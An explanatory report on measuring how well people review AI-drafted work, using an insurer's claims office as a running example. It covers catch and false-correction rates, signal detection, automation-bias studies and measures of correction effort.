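Much accessibility law concerns services to the public. The US Department of Justice's 2024 rule requires state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, including for content that vendors supply. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Extends ADA Title II Digital Accessibility Deadlines By One Year*, the department moved the main deadline in April 2026 to 26 April 2027, and the deadline for special districts and governments serving fewer than 50,000 people to 26 April 2028. The rule is a weak basis for demanding changes to a screen that only staff use. It also exempts some password-protected documents about individuals, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Extends Public Entities' Compliance Deadline For ADA-Related Website Accessibility*, and a reviewer's evidence may consist of such documents.

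The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers listed consumer products and services, not an employer's internal software. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to meet EU accessibility requirements once its rules for those systems apply.

Public employers face more direct rules. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act covers the technology that federal agencies use, including tools for their own staff. EU procurement law requires public buyers to take accessibility into account in specifications for products that their staff will use, except in duly justified cases. Buyers can cite the requirements in EN 301 549.

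A private insurer's main duty comes from employment law. The Americans with Disabilities Act and the EU's Employment Equality Directive require reasonable accommodation for disabled employees, and Britain's Equality Act requires reasonable adjustments. These duties depend on what a particular person needs to do the job, within limits of cost and practicality, so a certificate of WCAG conformity does not show that an insurer has met them. An insurer with a conforming review screen may still have to give its blind reviewer policies in a format she can read.

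## Measuring over-reliance with known errors

Reviewers who can open the policy don't always do so. Researchers who study automation bias argue that evaluators can detect this only by using outputs they already know to be right or wrong. When a draft is right, a handler who checked it and a handler who clicked "approve" without reading it make the same decision. In the insurer's office, someone who approved all 2,000 drafts unread would be right 95% of the time. The two handlers' decisions differ only on the wrong drafts, so an evaluator has to know which drafts are wrong to count how many each handler caught.

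Asking reviewers how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for testing them with known errors. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even accurate answers wouldn't measure over-reliance, because following advice is over-reliance only when the advice is wrong.

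Researchers have used known errors to measure over-reliance since the early cockpit studies. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the flight task with undergraduates. The experimenters chose in advance six events that the aid would fail to announce, so they could count every miss. Evaluators still use this basic design.

### Building the test set

The most useful errors are ones the AI system has actually made. An office can find them in complaints, appeals and corrected payments, but these sources will contain too many wrong refusals because customers seldom complain about being paid too much. A random audit also finds overpayments. If 5% of the AI's drafts are wrong, senior handlers who decide 600 closed claims again from scratch should find about 30 wrong drafts.

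Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoided this problem by running a working AI system on images of tumour tissue. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Dangerous errors may be too rare to collect this way, but an office can plant them, preferably by copying the pattern of a real failure into another claim.

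The errors should vary in both type and direction. Types might include an overlooked exclusion, a misread date or a wrong sum. Direction matters because if every known error is a wrong approval, a handler who refuses everything will catch them all. For a similar reason, Rosbach and colleagues balanced cases in which the AI estimated too high with cases in which it estimated too low. The evaluator should also record severity, because an average would hide the problem in an office that catches 90% of misspelt names but only 20% of wrongful refusals. To estimate the catch rate for ordinary work, the evaluator has to weight each type of error by how often it occurs in that work.

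The answer key must be very accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, accepted only datasets in which at least 90% of the labels were accurate. That threshold would be too low for an office where few drafts are wrong. Suppose the key identifies all 100 wrong drafts but also marks 2% of the 1,900 right ones as wrong. The "known errors" then include 38 correct drafts, and a perfect reviewer would appear to catch only 72% of the errors. Two senior handlers can decide each test claim independently, and the evaluator can leave out the claims on which they disagree, but the test then covers only clear cases.

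Reviewers must also be able to detect the error from the material they normally have. If the exclusion is in a document that nobody attached to the claim, a missed error is evidence of an incomplete file rather than over-reliance.

The set also needs right drafts. Without them, the evaluator can't measure false corrections, and reviewers soon learn to object to everything. Keeping the natural mix takes a lot of review time. At an error rate of 5%, a set with 30 errors has 600 drafts, which take one handler nine hours at 54 seconds each. The evaluator can instead raise the share of errors and still calculate *h* and *f*, because each is measured on only the wrong drafts or only the right ones, and then combine them with the office's real error rate. This works only if reviewers behave the same way when errors are common, and a handler who has found errors in three of ten drafts may well start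 reading more carefully.

Planted errors must not reach customers. The safest way to run the test is with closed claims, in a copy of the system that isn't connected to payments or outgoing mail. To test people in their normal queue, the software can put a hidden mark on each planted draft and block any decision that carries it. The office already has the correct decision for these claims, so the customer gets it without waiting for the test. Someone outside the review team should count the planted drafts that go in and come out each day, and remove them from any records used to train the AI. Staff should know that these tests take place, but not which drafts are planted.

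### Catch rate, false corrections and the total

Suppose the office tests its reviewers and applies the results to a day on which they look at every draft.

| | Draft is wrong (100) | Draft is right (1,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changes or rejects it | 60 caught | 76 spoiled |
| Reviewer accepts it | 40 missed | 1,824 rightly accepted |

The catch rate *h* is 60/100, or 60%, and the false-correction rate *f* is 76/1,900, or 4%. The reviewer missed the remaining 40% of wrong drafts, which is the over-reliance rate. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same four outcomes but call them correct and wrong "overriding" and correct and wrong "adherence".

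The review takes 30 staff hours and raises the number of wrong decisions that reach customers from 100 to 116, even though the reviewers catch most errors and leave 96% of right drafts alone. The 116 wrong decisions are the 40 errors they miss plus the 76 right drafts they make wrong.

Review lowers the number of wrong decisions only if the residual error rate is below the original one:

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *e*.

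Subtracting *e*(1 − *h*) from both sides gives

*e·h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

To pass the test, reviewers must fix more outputs than they spoil. In the office, they fix 3.0% of all drafts (*e·h*) but spoil 3.8% ((1 − *e*)·*f*), so review fails. With a catch rate of 60%, it would pass only if the false-correction rate were below about 3.2%.

Solving for *e* instead gives *e* > *f*/(*h* + *f*), which is 6.25% here. The same reviewers would therefore reduce errors if the AI system were less accurate. If 10% of drafts were wrong, they would cut wrong decisions from 200 to 152. If an office installs a more accurate model and keeps its review step unchanged, the step may start to add more errors than it removes, even though the reviewers perform no worse than before.

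The condition assumes that reviewers properly correct every error they catch. If they correct only nine in ten, six of the 60 caught drafts stay wrong and the total rises to 122. The condition also counts all wrong decisions equally. Review still reduces the total harm if the 60 errors that reviewers caught would have done, on average, more than about 1.3 times as much harm as the 76 they introduced. This is plausible where the caught errors are wrongful refusals and the new ones are small mistakes in a sum, but the office has to record severity to know.

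Schoeffer and colleagues derive two further limits for yes-or-no decisions. Reviewers who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones override both equally often (*h* = *f*), so on average they can't improve on an AI that is right more than half the time. And if the override rate is more than twice the AI's error rate, accuracy falls however well reviewers choose. In the office, that limit is 200 overrides a day. Above it, even reviewers who caught all 100 wrong drafts would spoil more than 100 right ones. An override rate above the limit therefore proves that review is harmful, but a lower rate doesn't prove that review helps, as the two teams that each overrode 89 drafts show.

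### Ability and readiness to object

The catch rate and the false-correction rate tend to rise together, because a suspicious reviewer objects to more drafts, both correct and wrong. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a way to measure a reviewer's ability to recognise wrong drafts separately from their readiness to object.

Imagine that every draft gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for wrong drafts, and that the reviewer objects when the impression passes a personal threshold. If the impressions from right drafts and from wrong drafts each follow a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the reviewer:

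*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)].

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two curves and is zero for a reviewer who can't tell the drafts apart. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

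For the office, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.04) is −1.75, which gives a *d′* of about 2.0 and a *c* of about 0.75. The reviewers can tell wrong drafts from right ones fairly well, and they lean towards accepting drafts.

Suppose a manager responds to the 40 missed errors by telling reviewers to be more suspicious. Their ability stays the same, but *c* drops to 0.25. The catch rate rises to 77%, but the false-correction rate also rises, to 10.6%, and 223 wrong decisions go out. If the manager instead tells reviewers to change a draft only when they have firm grounds, and *c* rises to 1.25, they catch only 40% of the errors but the total number of wrong decisions falls to 83. An office that set a target for the catch rate alone would choose the first instruction, despite the additional wrong decisions. Raising *d′*, for example by making the policy quicker to consult, is the only way to improve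 the catch rate without more false corrections.

The two numbers may also help distinguish the weak and strong forms of automation bias. A reviewer who never opens the policy has less information for judging the draft and should show a low *d′*. One who reads the exclusion but still defers to the draft may show a high *c*. This is an interpretation, though, and a screen recording is better evidence of what the reviewer did.

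The bell curves are an assumption too. If half of the errors are visible in the draft and half only in the policy, a reviewer who never opens the policy may catch nearly all of the first kind and none of the second. A single *d′* describes neither, so calculating it separately for each type of error is better. The formulas also fail when a reviewer catches everything or spoils nothing, because *z* is then infinite. Evaluators usually add half a case to each cell of the table to avoid this.

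### Asking for an answer before the advice

Suppose a claims handler accepts a draft that wrongly refuses a claim. The draft may have misled her, or she might have refused the claim without it. To find out which, researchers ask reviewers for an initial answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives their definitions case by case. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct final answers among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct final answers among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

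Suppose the handler decides 100 past claims. On 20, her first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and she changes to the right answer on 14, so her relative AI reliance is 70%. On ten, her first answer is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on six, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. On the other four of those ten, she gives up a right answer after seeing wrong advice, which is about as close as a test can come to observing automation bias. The remaining 70 claims, on which she and the AI were both right or both wrong, don't enter either measure.

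Evaluators need to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Readers who saw only one of these results could mistake the explanations for a clear success or a clear failure.

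This design has also produced evidence that under-reliance can be the larger problem. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw the advice of an AI that was right about 80% of the time, and decided again. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. The researchers concluded that failing to use good advice was more common, and did more damage, than following bad advice.

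The order of events may partly explain this. Someone who has just committed to a diagnosis has an answer to defend. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people can anchor on their first guess, and note that many real workplaces never ask for one. The insurer's handlers normally see the draft straight away, so a test that makes them decide first adds a step of independent thought and will probably understate their over-reliance. An office could use the decide-first design to find out why errors get through, but measure *h* and *f* with the draft on screen from the start.

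### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Most of this research defines appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this definition because people could not know whether the advice was right when they decided.

A claims handler reviews AI drafts for ten claims whose receipts were destroyed in a flood. On such claims, the AI is right seven times out of ten and the handler's own judgement is right five times out of ten, and nothing in the files shows which is right on a given claim. Her best policy is to follow the AI on all ten, which means accepting three wrong drafts. Under the usual definition, she has over-relied three times, although any other policy would have been worse.

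Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information, and over-reliance is anything above it. They then measure how much a person's mistakes lower their score, on a scale from a baseline to a benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better, and the benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score.

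Suppose the baseline is 80 points, the benchmark is 90, and the reviewers score 82. Suppose also that a rational decision-maker who had to follow the AI as often as they did would score 89. The reviewers' reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, is (90 − 89)/10 = 0.1. Their discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases, is (89 − 82)/10 = 0.7. These reviewers need help identifying doubtful drafts, since telling them to trust the AI less would achieve very little.

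Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions and found much the same pattern. Most of the loss in performance came from participants following the AI on the wrong questions. They also followed it too often, which the original researchers had suspected was why explanations failed to help, but this lowered their performance only a little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that nearly every group would have done better by always accepting its answer. An experiment with such a gap can hardly show that human review works, whatever the participants do.

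The critique is convincing on how to judge a reviewer and what to fix. But a missed error gives the customer a wrong decision whether or not it was reasonable to accept the draft, so the office still has to know its catch rate. The benchmark is also hard to calculate for claims work. Guo and colleagues could only estimate a range for it where every case is different. Their framework also has people choose between two answers, while a claims handler can write a third. A simpler way to use the idea is to exclude errors that nobody could detect from the file when scoring a reviewer, and count them separately as errors that review can't stop.

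### One result, several bias rates

Published "automation bias rates" can be hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. For example, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum a specimen needs for direct DNA sequencing.

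In 38 cases, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues divided this by all 560 estimates made with the AI and reported an automation bias rate of 7%. But this kind of error was impossible in many of the 560, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. If the expert had been right and the AI wrong in, say, 150 cases, the rate would be 25%, and relative self-reliance would be at most 75%. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, so 57% of switches were harmful. All of these calculations are correct, but only the rate based on cases where the AI was wrong measures how often bad advice succeeds.

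*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists formulas for reliance that divide by all cases, by all initial disagreements, or by correct advice only. In its data from 330 clinicians, agreement between people and AI reached 81%. That figure does not by itself show heavy reliance, because it includes every case on which the clinician would have given the same answer alone.

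The 7% may also include some ordinary inconsistency. An expert who puts a borderline image at 27% one week might put it at 23% two weeks later with no AI involved. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

A count of errors also doesn't capture their size. Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown, and the experts made 19 of these harmful switches with it and 19 without. But with the countdown, their answers in those cases were further from the truth, by 27.8 percentage points on average instead of 19.4. Though there were few such cases, the rate alone would have shown no effect of time pressure.

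When an AI's output is an amount, evaluators can measure its influence with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's figure divided by the distance between that figure and the person's first answer. If a handler values a claim at £400, the AI proposes £600 and she settles on £500, the weight is 0.5. The pathology experts averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure. Influence helps when the AI's figure is closer to the truth than the person's first answer. In this study it often was, and the experts' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI than without it.

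### Recent experiments

In the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects people from bad advice. All 44 physicians in the study had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received the errors.

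Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the difference doesn't come from a small number of users.

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, and both groups had good advice on three of them. If the whole difference arose on the other three, the loss there was about 28 points. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. A physician who recognized and ignored a planted error would still have lacked the help that the other group received. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the loss of useful advice rather than automation bias. An office can avoid this ambiguity by including some claims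 without a draft.

Shi and colleagues did include unaided work, on a much larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions and records in which an AI might have behaved deceptively or unsafely. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's confidence. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer for each item.

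Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with the candidate answers. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items the model got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. Because the model was wrong on 34.7% of items, the fall lowered overall accuracy by about 5.6 points and the rise raised it by about 4.8. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have missed that people became over two fifths less likely to answer correctly when the model was wrong. A second form of assistance, in which a different model split each task into parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on that model's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

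Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not prove that the assistance caused the change. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so different kinds of people may have taken part in each. They also sorted the items by answers the model gave on its own, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. The percentages describe groups of three crowdworkers, so an individual claims handler's catch rate could be quite different. Still, the fall is large, appeared with both forms of assistance, and fits the results of the randomised trial.

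*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports another case in which an overall score improved but error detection did not. The share of cases that people handled appropriately rose by two to four percentage points when explanations were added to the AI advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes that distorted the apparent effect of assistance and nearly misled them. On one dataset, older data had given the unaided condition about seven raters per item, against about three in the assisted conditions, and a larger group votes more accurately. On another, their software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because raters had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of answers from one assisted condition, where the screen controlled the format.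 An office that compares handlers with and without drafts should check that it scores both in the same way and loses equally few answers from each.

### How many errors and how many reviewers

A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate. If reviewers catch all of 30 known errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, by the same reasoning that gave 18% for 15 handlers. With 100 wrong drafts a day, nine or ten could get through. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the office would need reviewers to catch all of 299 known errors.

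For the same reason, scores on such a test are a poor way to rank staff. A handler who catches 18 of 30 known errors has a catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%.

The gain from pooling many reviewers' results depends on the intra-reviewer correlation, ρ, which measures how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. If *m* reviewers each judge *k* errors, the effective number of independent observations is

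*mk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

With 20 reviewers, 30 errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of answers is 600/3.9, or about 154. For a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 for 600 independent answers. Adding more errors per reviewer soon stops helping, because with 20 reviewers the effective number cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200. Forty reviewers with 15 errors each also give 600 answers, but the effective number rises to 250.

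The correlation has a large effect on the calculation, and the office has to estimate it from a pilot. Cabitza and colleagues used 0.75 for repeated answers from the same clinician, and at that value the 600 answers would count as only about 26 independent ones. The office can ignore differences between reviewers as a source of sampling error if the 20 reviewers are its whole staff and it only wants to know how they perform, but not if it wants the result to hold for the people it hires next year.

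Answers also cluster by error. If all 20 reviewers see the same 30 errors, the office gets 600 answers but samples only 30 of the mistakes its AI system can make, and one obscure exclusion that everybody overlooks will lower the whole result. Drawing each reviewer's 30 errors from a pool of several hundred gives a better estimate for the same amount of work.

The correct drafts in the test need at least as much attention as the errors. In the office, review does harm at a false-correction rate of 4% and starts to help just below 3.2%. The office needs roughly 2,000 independent judgements of correct drafts to tell these rates apart with 95% confidence, and more once it allows for clustering.

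## Measuring the effort of correction

A catch rate measures the share of errors that the insurer's reviewers notice, but not how much work the AI drafts leave them. Translation companies have long needed to measure this work because they pay people to correct machine translations, a job they call post-editing. Researchers who study post-editing, and others who study productivity in offices and software teams, argue that correction effort shows both how good the output is, since a letter that needs one comma is better than one that needs rewriting, and what the organisation pays to keep the output right.

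Effort is also easier to record than a catch rate. A test with known errors takes up senior handlers' time and covers a few hundred drafts, whereas software can time every review, and nobody has to know which drafts are wrong. But a reviewer who checks nothing also makes no effort, so a low figure is a good sign only if the reviewer checked the drafts.

### Time, typing and thought

In *Repairing Texts* (2001), the German translation scholar Hans Krings divided post-editing effort into three kinds, a division researchers still use. Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Technical effort is the physical work of changing the text by typing, deleting and moving words. Cognitive effort is the mental work of finding the errors and deciding what to do about them. Temporal effort includes the other two, because typing and thinking both take time.

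A timer records temporal effort from when the draft appears on the screen until the reviewer submits a decision. The main difficulty is long gaps, since the timer keeps running if the reviewer takes a phone call. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) studied professional text editors and handled these gaps by discarding every correction that took more than 250 seconds, about 2% of the total. An office should choose its cut-off before looking at the data, because a lower cut-off produces a shorter average.

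Software can measure technical effort by logging each keystroke, or by comparing the draft with the final text and counting the differences, which gives an edit distance. The two measures can differ. For example, a handler who types a 40-character sentence and then deletes it has pressed about 80 keys, but the edit distance is zero.

Researchers can't record cognitive effort directly, so they look for signs of it. A keystroke log shows pauses, and a long pause before an edit may mean that the reviewer was working something out. An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where on the screen the reviewer is looking. It can show whether her gaze moved back and forth between the draft and the policy, but not whether she understood what she read.

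Evaluators can also ask reviewers to rate their own workload, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a session, the reviewer rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and her own performance from 0 to 100. For performance, a high rating means she did badly. She then picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of items, the one that added more to her workload. The number of times she picks an item becomes its weight.

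Suppose a handler rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, performance at 40, frustration at 40 and physical demand at 10. The plain average is 50. If she picked them five, four, three, two, one and zero times, in that order, in the paired comparisons, the weighted score is 980/15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the comparisons and report the plain average, so readers should check which version a study used before comparing scores.

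NASA-TLX gives one score for a whole session, so it doesn't show which drafts were hard. Like a timer, it also can't distinguish easy review from no review, because a handler who approves drafts unread will truthfully report a low workload.

### Edit rate

The best-known measure of technical effort is the human-targeted translation edit rate, usually shortened to HTER. A person corrects the machine's output, changing only what is necessary, and software finds the smallest number of edits that turns the output into the corrected version. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a block of words. Then

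HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected version.

An AI draft reads "We will pay your claim for spoiled food within ten days." The handler changes it to "We will pay £200 of your claim for spoiled food within five days." She inserted two words ("£200" and "of") and replaced one ("ten" with "five"). The corrected sentence has 13 words, so the edit rate is 3/13, or about 23%.

"Human-targeted" means the software compares the output with a correction of that same output. Comparing it with an independently written answer would count every difference in wording as a fault. Vadehra and colleagues describe earlier research on grammar correction in which human editors and the language model GPT-3.5 made two to three times as many edits as other systems. Judges ranked these more heavily edited versions significantly higher, but they scored badly against independent references.

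The edit rate still depends on who corrects the draft. Some handlers rewrite clumsy sentences that others would leave alone, and the rate counts edits that spoil a correct draft as well as edits that repair a wrong one. Instructions to make only necessary changes reduce this variation but don't remove it, because people disagree about what is necessary. In another earlier study that Vadehra and colleagues cite, three people marked 200 sentences as correct or incorrect, and agreement between any two was poor (0.4 at best).

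### What edit counts leave out

Suppose the AI drafts "We will pay your claim for spoiled food" and the handler, after reading the policy for several minutes, inserts "not". The edit rate is one word in nine, or 11%, less than half the rate for the sentence about the £200, although this edit reverses the decision. If the policy had covered the claim, she would have done the same reading and the edit rate would have been zero.

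Vadehra and colleagues measured how much correction effort edit counts fail to capture. They took 5,789 sentences from two standard collections for testing grammar tools and prepared three versions of each: the original and the outputs of two automatic correctors. Between them, eight professional editors at Scribendi, an editing company, corrected all 17,367 versions while survey software timed them. A different editor handled each version of a sentence.

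The editors took 31.2 seconds on average to correct an original sentence, and 26.8 or 27.5 seconds, depending on the tool, to correct a version that a tool had already corrected. The tools saved only about four seconds a sentence, or 12 to 14%, even though the researchers rated them as strong. Editors who worked on a tool's version also saw the original, so they had two sentences to read, which may partly explain why the saving was small. Reviewers who have to compare a draft with its source also have two texts to read.

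The researchers then tried to predict editing time from the number and type of edits and the length of the sentence. Their best models' predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the real times, accounting for about a third of the variation. Rewording had by far the largest effect on time, about five times that of spelling. Deciding whether a sentence needed any correction was also among the larger influences, but an edit count doesn't capture that effort when the sentence is left unchanged.

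Edit counts can also overstate effort. If a handler cuts a paragraph and pastes it higher up, a simple character-level edit distance may count every letter twice, once as a deletion and once as an insertion. HTER allows for moves within the text, but if she pastes 80 words from the policy into the letter, it still counts 80 insertions for a few seconds' work.

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, propose a measure that handles moved and copied blocks better. It borrows a method from file compression, Lempel-Ziv 77, which reads a text from left to right and splits it into phrases, each one the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier in the text. If *S* is the draft, *T* the corrected version and *LZ* the number of phrases, the distance is

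*d*(*S* → *T*) = *LZ*(*S* followed by *T*) − *LZ*(*S*).

If the corrected version is identical to the draft, it adds hardly any phrases, because the method can copy the whole text at once. Moving a paragraph adds a few phrases, and writing new text adds many.

To test their compression distance, Devatine and Abraham had an AI model answer 200 accounting questions in French. Four accounting experts each corrected all 200 answers with the right information available, which gave 800 timed edits. When the calculation treated that information as text the experts could copy from, the compression distance correlated with editing time at 0.81. The correlation was 0.59 for the character-by-character distance and 0.28 for the translation edit rate. The researchers work for a company, Tiime, and were testing their own invention on a small group, so these figures need independent confirmation.

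They also tested the compression distance on 1,047 machine-translated passages that five professional translators had corrected with a tool that didn't support moving blocks of text. It did no better than the character count. Both measures had a correlation with keystrokes above 0.8 for every translator, but their correlation with time ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. Even a good edit distance thus seems to track typing more closely than total work, as one would expect if translators spend much of their time reading and thinking. An office that can use only one measure should probably record time.

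### A time budget

The insurer's office also writes reports on larger losses, which take 20 minutes each by hand. With AI drafts, a handler spends 5 minutes reading each one. Suppose 30% of the drafts then need a fix that takes 12 minutes, and 5% need a rewrite that takes 20. The mean time per report is

5 + (0.30 × 12) + (0.05 × 20) = 5 + 3.6 + 1 = 9.6 minutes.

The drafts save 10.4 minutes a report on average, or 52%. More than half of the remaining time is spent reading, which an edit count would not measure. The time also varies widely, with 65% of reports taking 5 minutes, 30% taking 17 and 5% taking 25, which is longer than writing them by hand.

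Recording such a budget every week can reveal that the AI system has changed. If a new version of the model raised the share of drafts needing a fix from 30% to 45%, the mean time would rise to 11.4 minutes, as long as handlers kept reading carefully.

Now suppose that they stop reading carefully. They glance at each draft for one minute and notice only half of the faulty ones, so they fix 15% and rewrite 2.5%. The mean becomes

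1 + (0.15 × 12) + (0.025 × 20) = 3.3 minutes.

The apparent saving rises from 52% to about 84%, and the edit rate falls by about half. The drafts are the same, although both changes make them look better. Now 17.5% of reports go out with a fault, which a manager could not tell from the time sheets alone.

The time budget should also include the later work of fixing those faults. Glancing saves 6.3 minutes on each report. If a fault that reaches a customer takes more than 36 minutes to fix (6.3/0.175), glancing takes the office more time overall than careful reading. Complaints about a damaged house can easily take longer than that, but another department often handles them, so the reviewers' timers never record the work.

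Software companies also see work move to a later stage. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes research at MIT and the Wharton School using data from over 100,000 developers. With AI agents that write code alongside them, developers produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more software releases. The researchers blamed "human bottlenecks" in the later stages, and an engineering manager interviewed by IT Brew named testing and review among them. The office should therefore time a report until it is finished, not just until the draft is ready.

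### When correcting takes more work than accepting

The time budget treats effort as a result of draft quality. Effort also influences what reviewers do, because correcting a draft takes more work than the one click needed to approve it. The carbon dioxide experiment by Beck and colleagues tested this. Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten suggested figures, one per table. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type the right value. The researchers scored the last seven tables, in which four figures were wrong and three were right.

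Participants who had to type a value flagged fewer figures. They missed more of the wrong ones but made fewer false corrections. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% in the other group. That difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison but disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. The reductions in flags and false corrections remained in the regression.

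These results come from the 2025 preprint. Beck and colleagues published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, and its abstract again reports fewer corrections and more accepted errors. Neither abstract mentions the fall in false corrections, so someone who read only the abstracts would think the extra step did only harm. The fairer reading is that the step made participants more reluctant to object to any figure, right or wrong.

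Whether that reluctance helps depends on the error rate. Over half of the scored figures in the experiment were wrong, whereas 95% of the office's drafts are right, so reducing false corrections would matter much more there. Making handlers type a correction could lower the total number of wrong decisions while letting more of the AI's own errors through. One table also strongly influenced the false corrections. Its suggested figure was right, but recognizing this took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

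The type of error mattered far more than the extra step. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

These failures could not be detected from the time participants spent. They averaged 54 seconds on tables with a wrong suggestion and 55 on tables with a right one, and 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. The raw correlation between total time and accuracy was negligible, at below 0.04. A reviewer who doesn't understand a rule can spend a minute on a table and still accept the wrong figure.

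The regression results differ slightly. With the other factors held constant, participants who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also made more false corrections. Beck and colleagues advise interpreting this cautiously. Although a four-second approval is still a warning sign, spending 55 seconds does not show that a reviewer checked the output well.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much effort the AI saved. The task was also short, and the burden of typing corrections might grow over a full working day.

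### Measured and perceived time

Asking people how much time AI saves them is easier than timing them, but their answers can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, software developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down by an estimated 19%. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the developers were probably wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

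METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

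METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One did not submit work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

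An insurer can avoid part of this problem because it assigns the work. If the evaluator picks the claims and decides at random which ones come with a draft, handlers can't keep the hardest claims out of the comparison. Once handlers are used to drafts, they may still rush or resent the claims without them, so the office should measure the baseline without drafts early.

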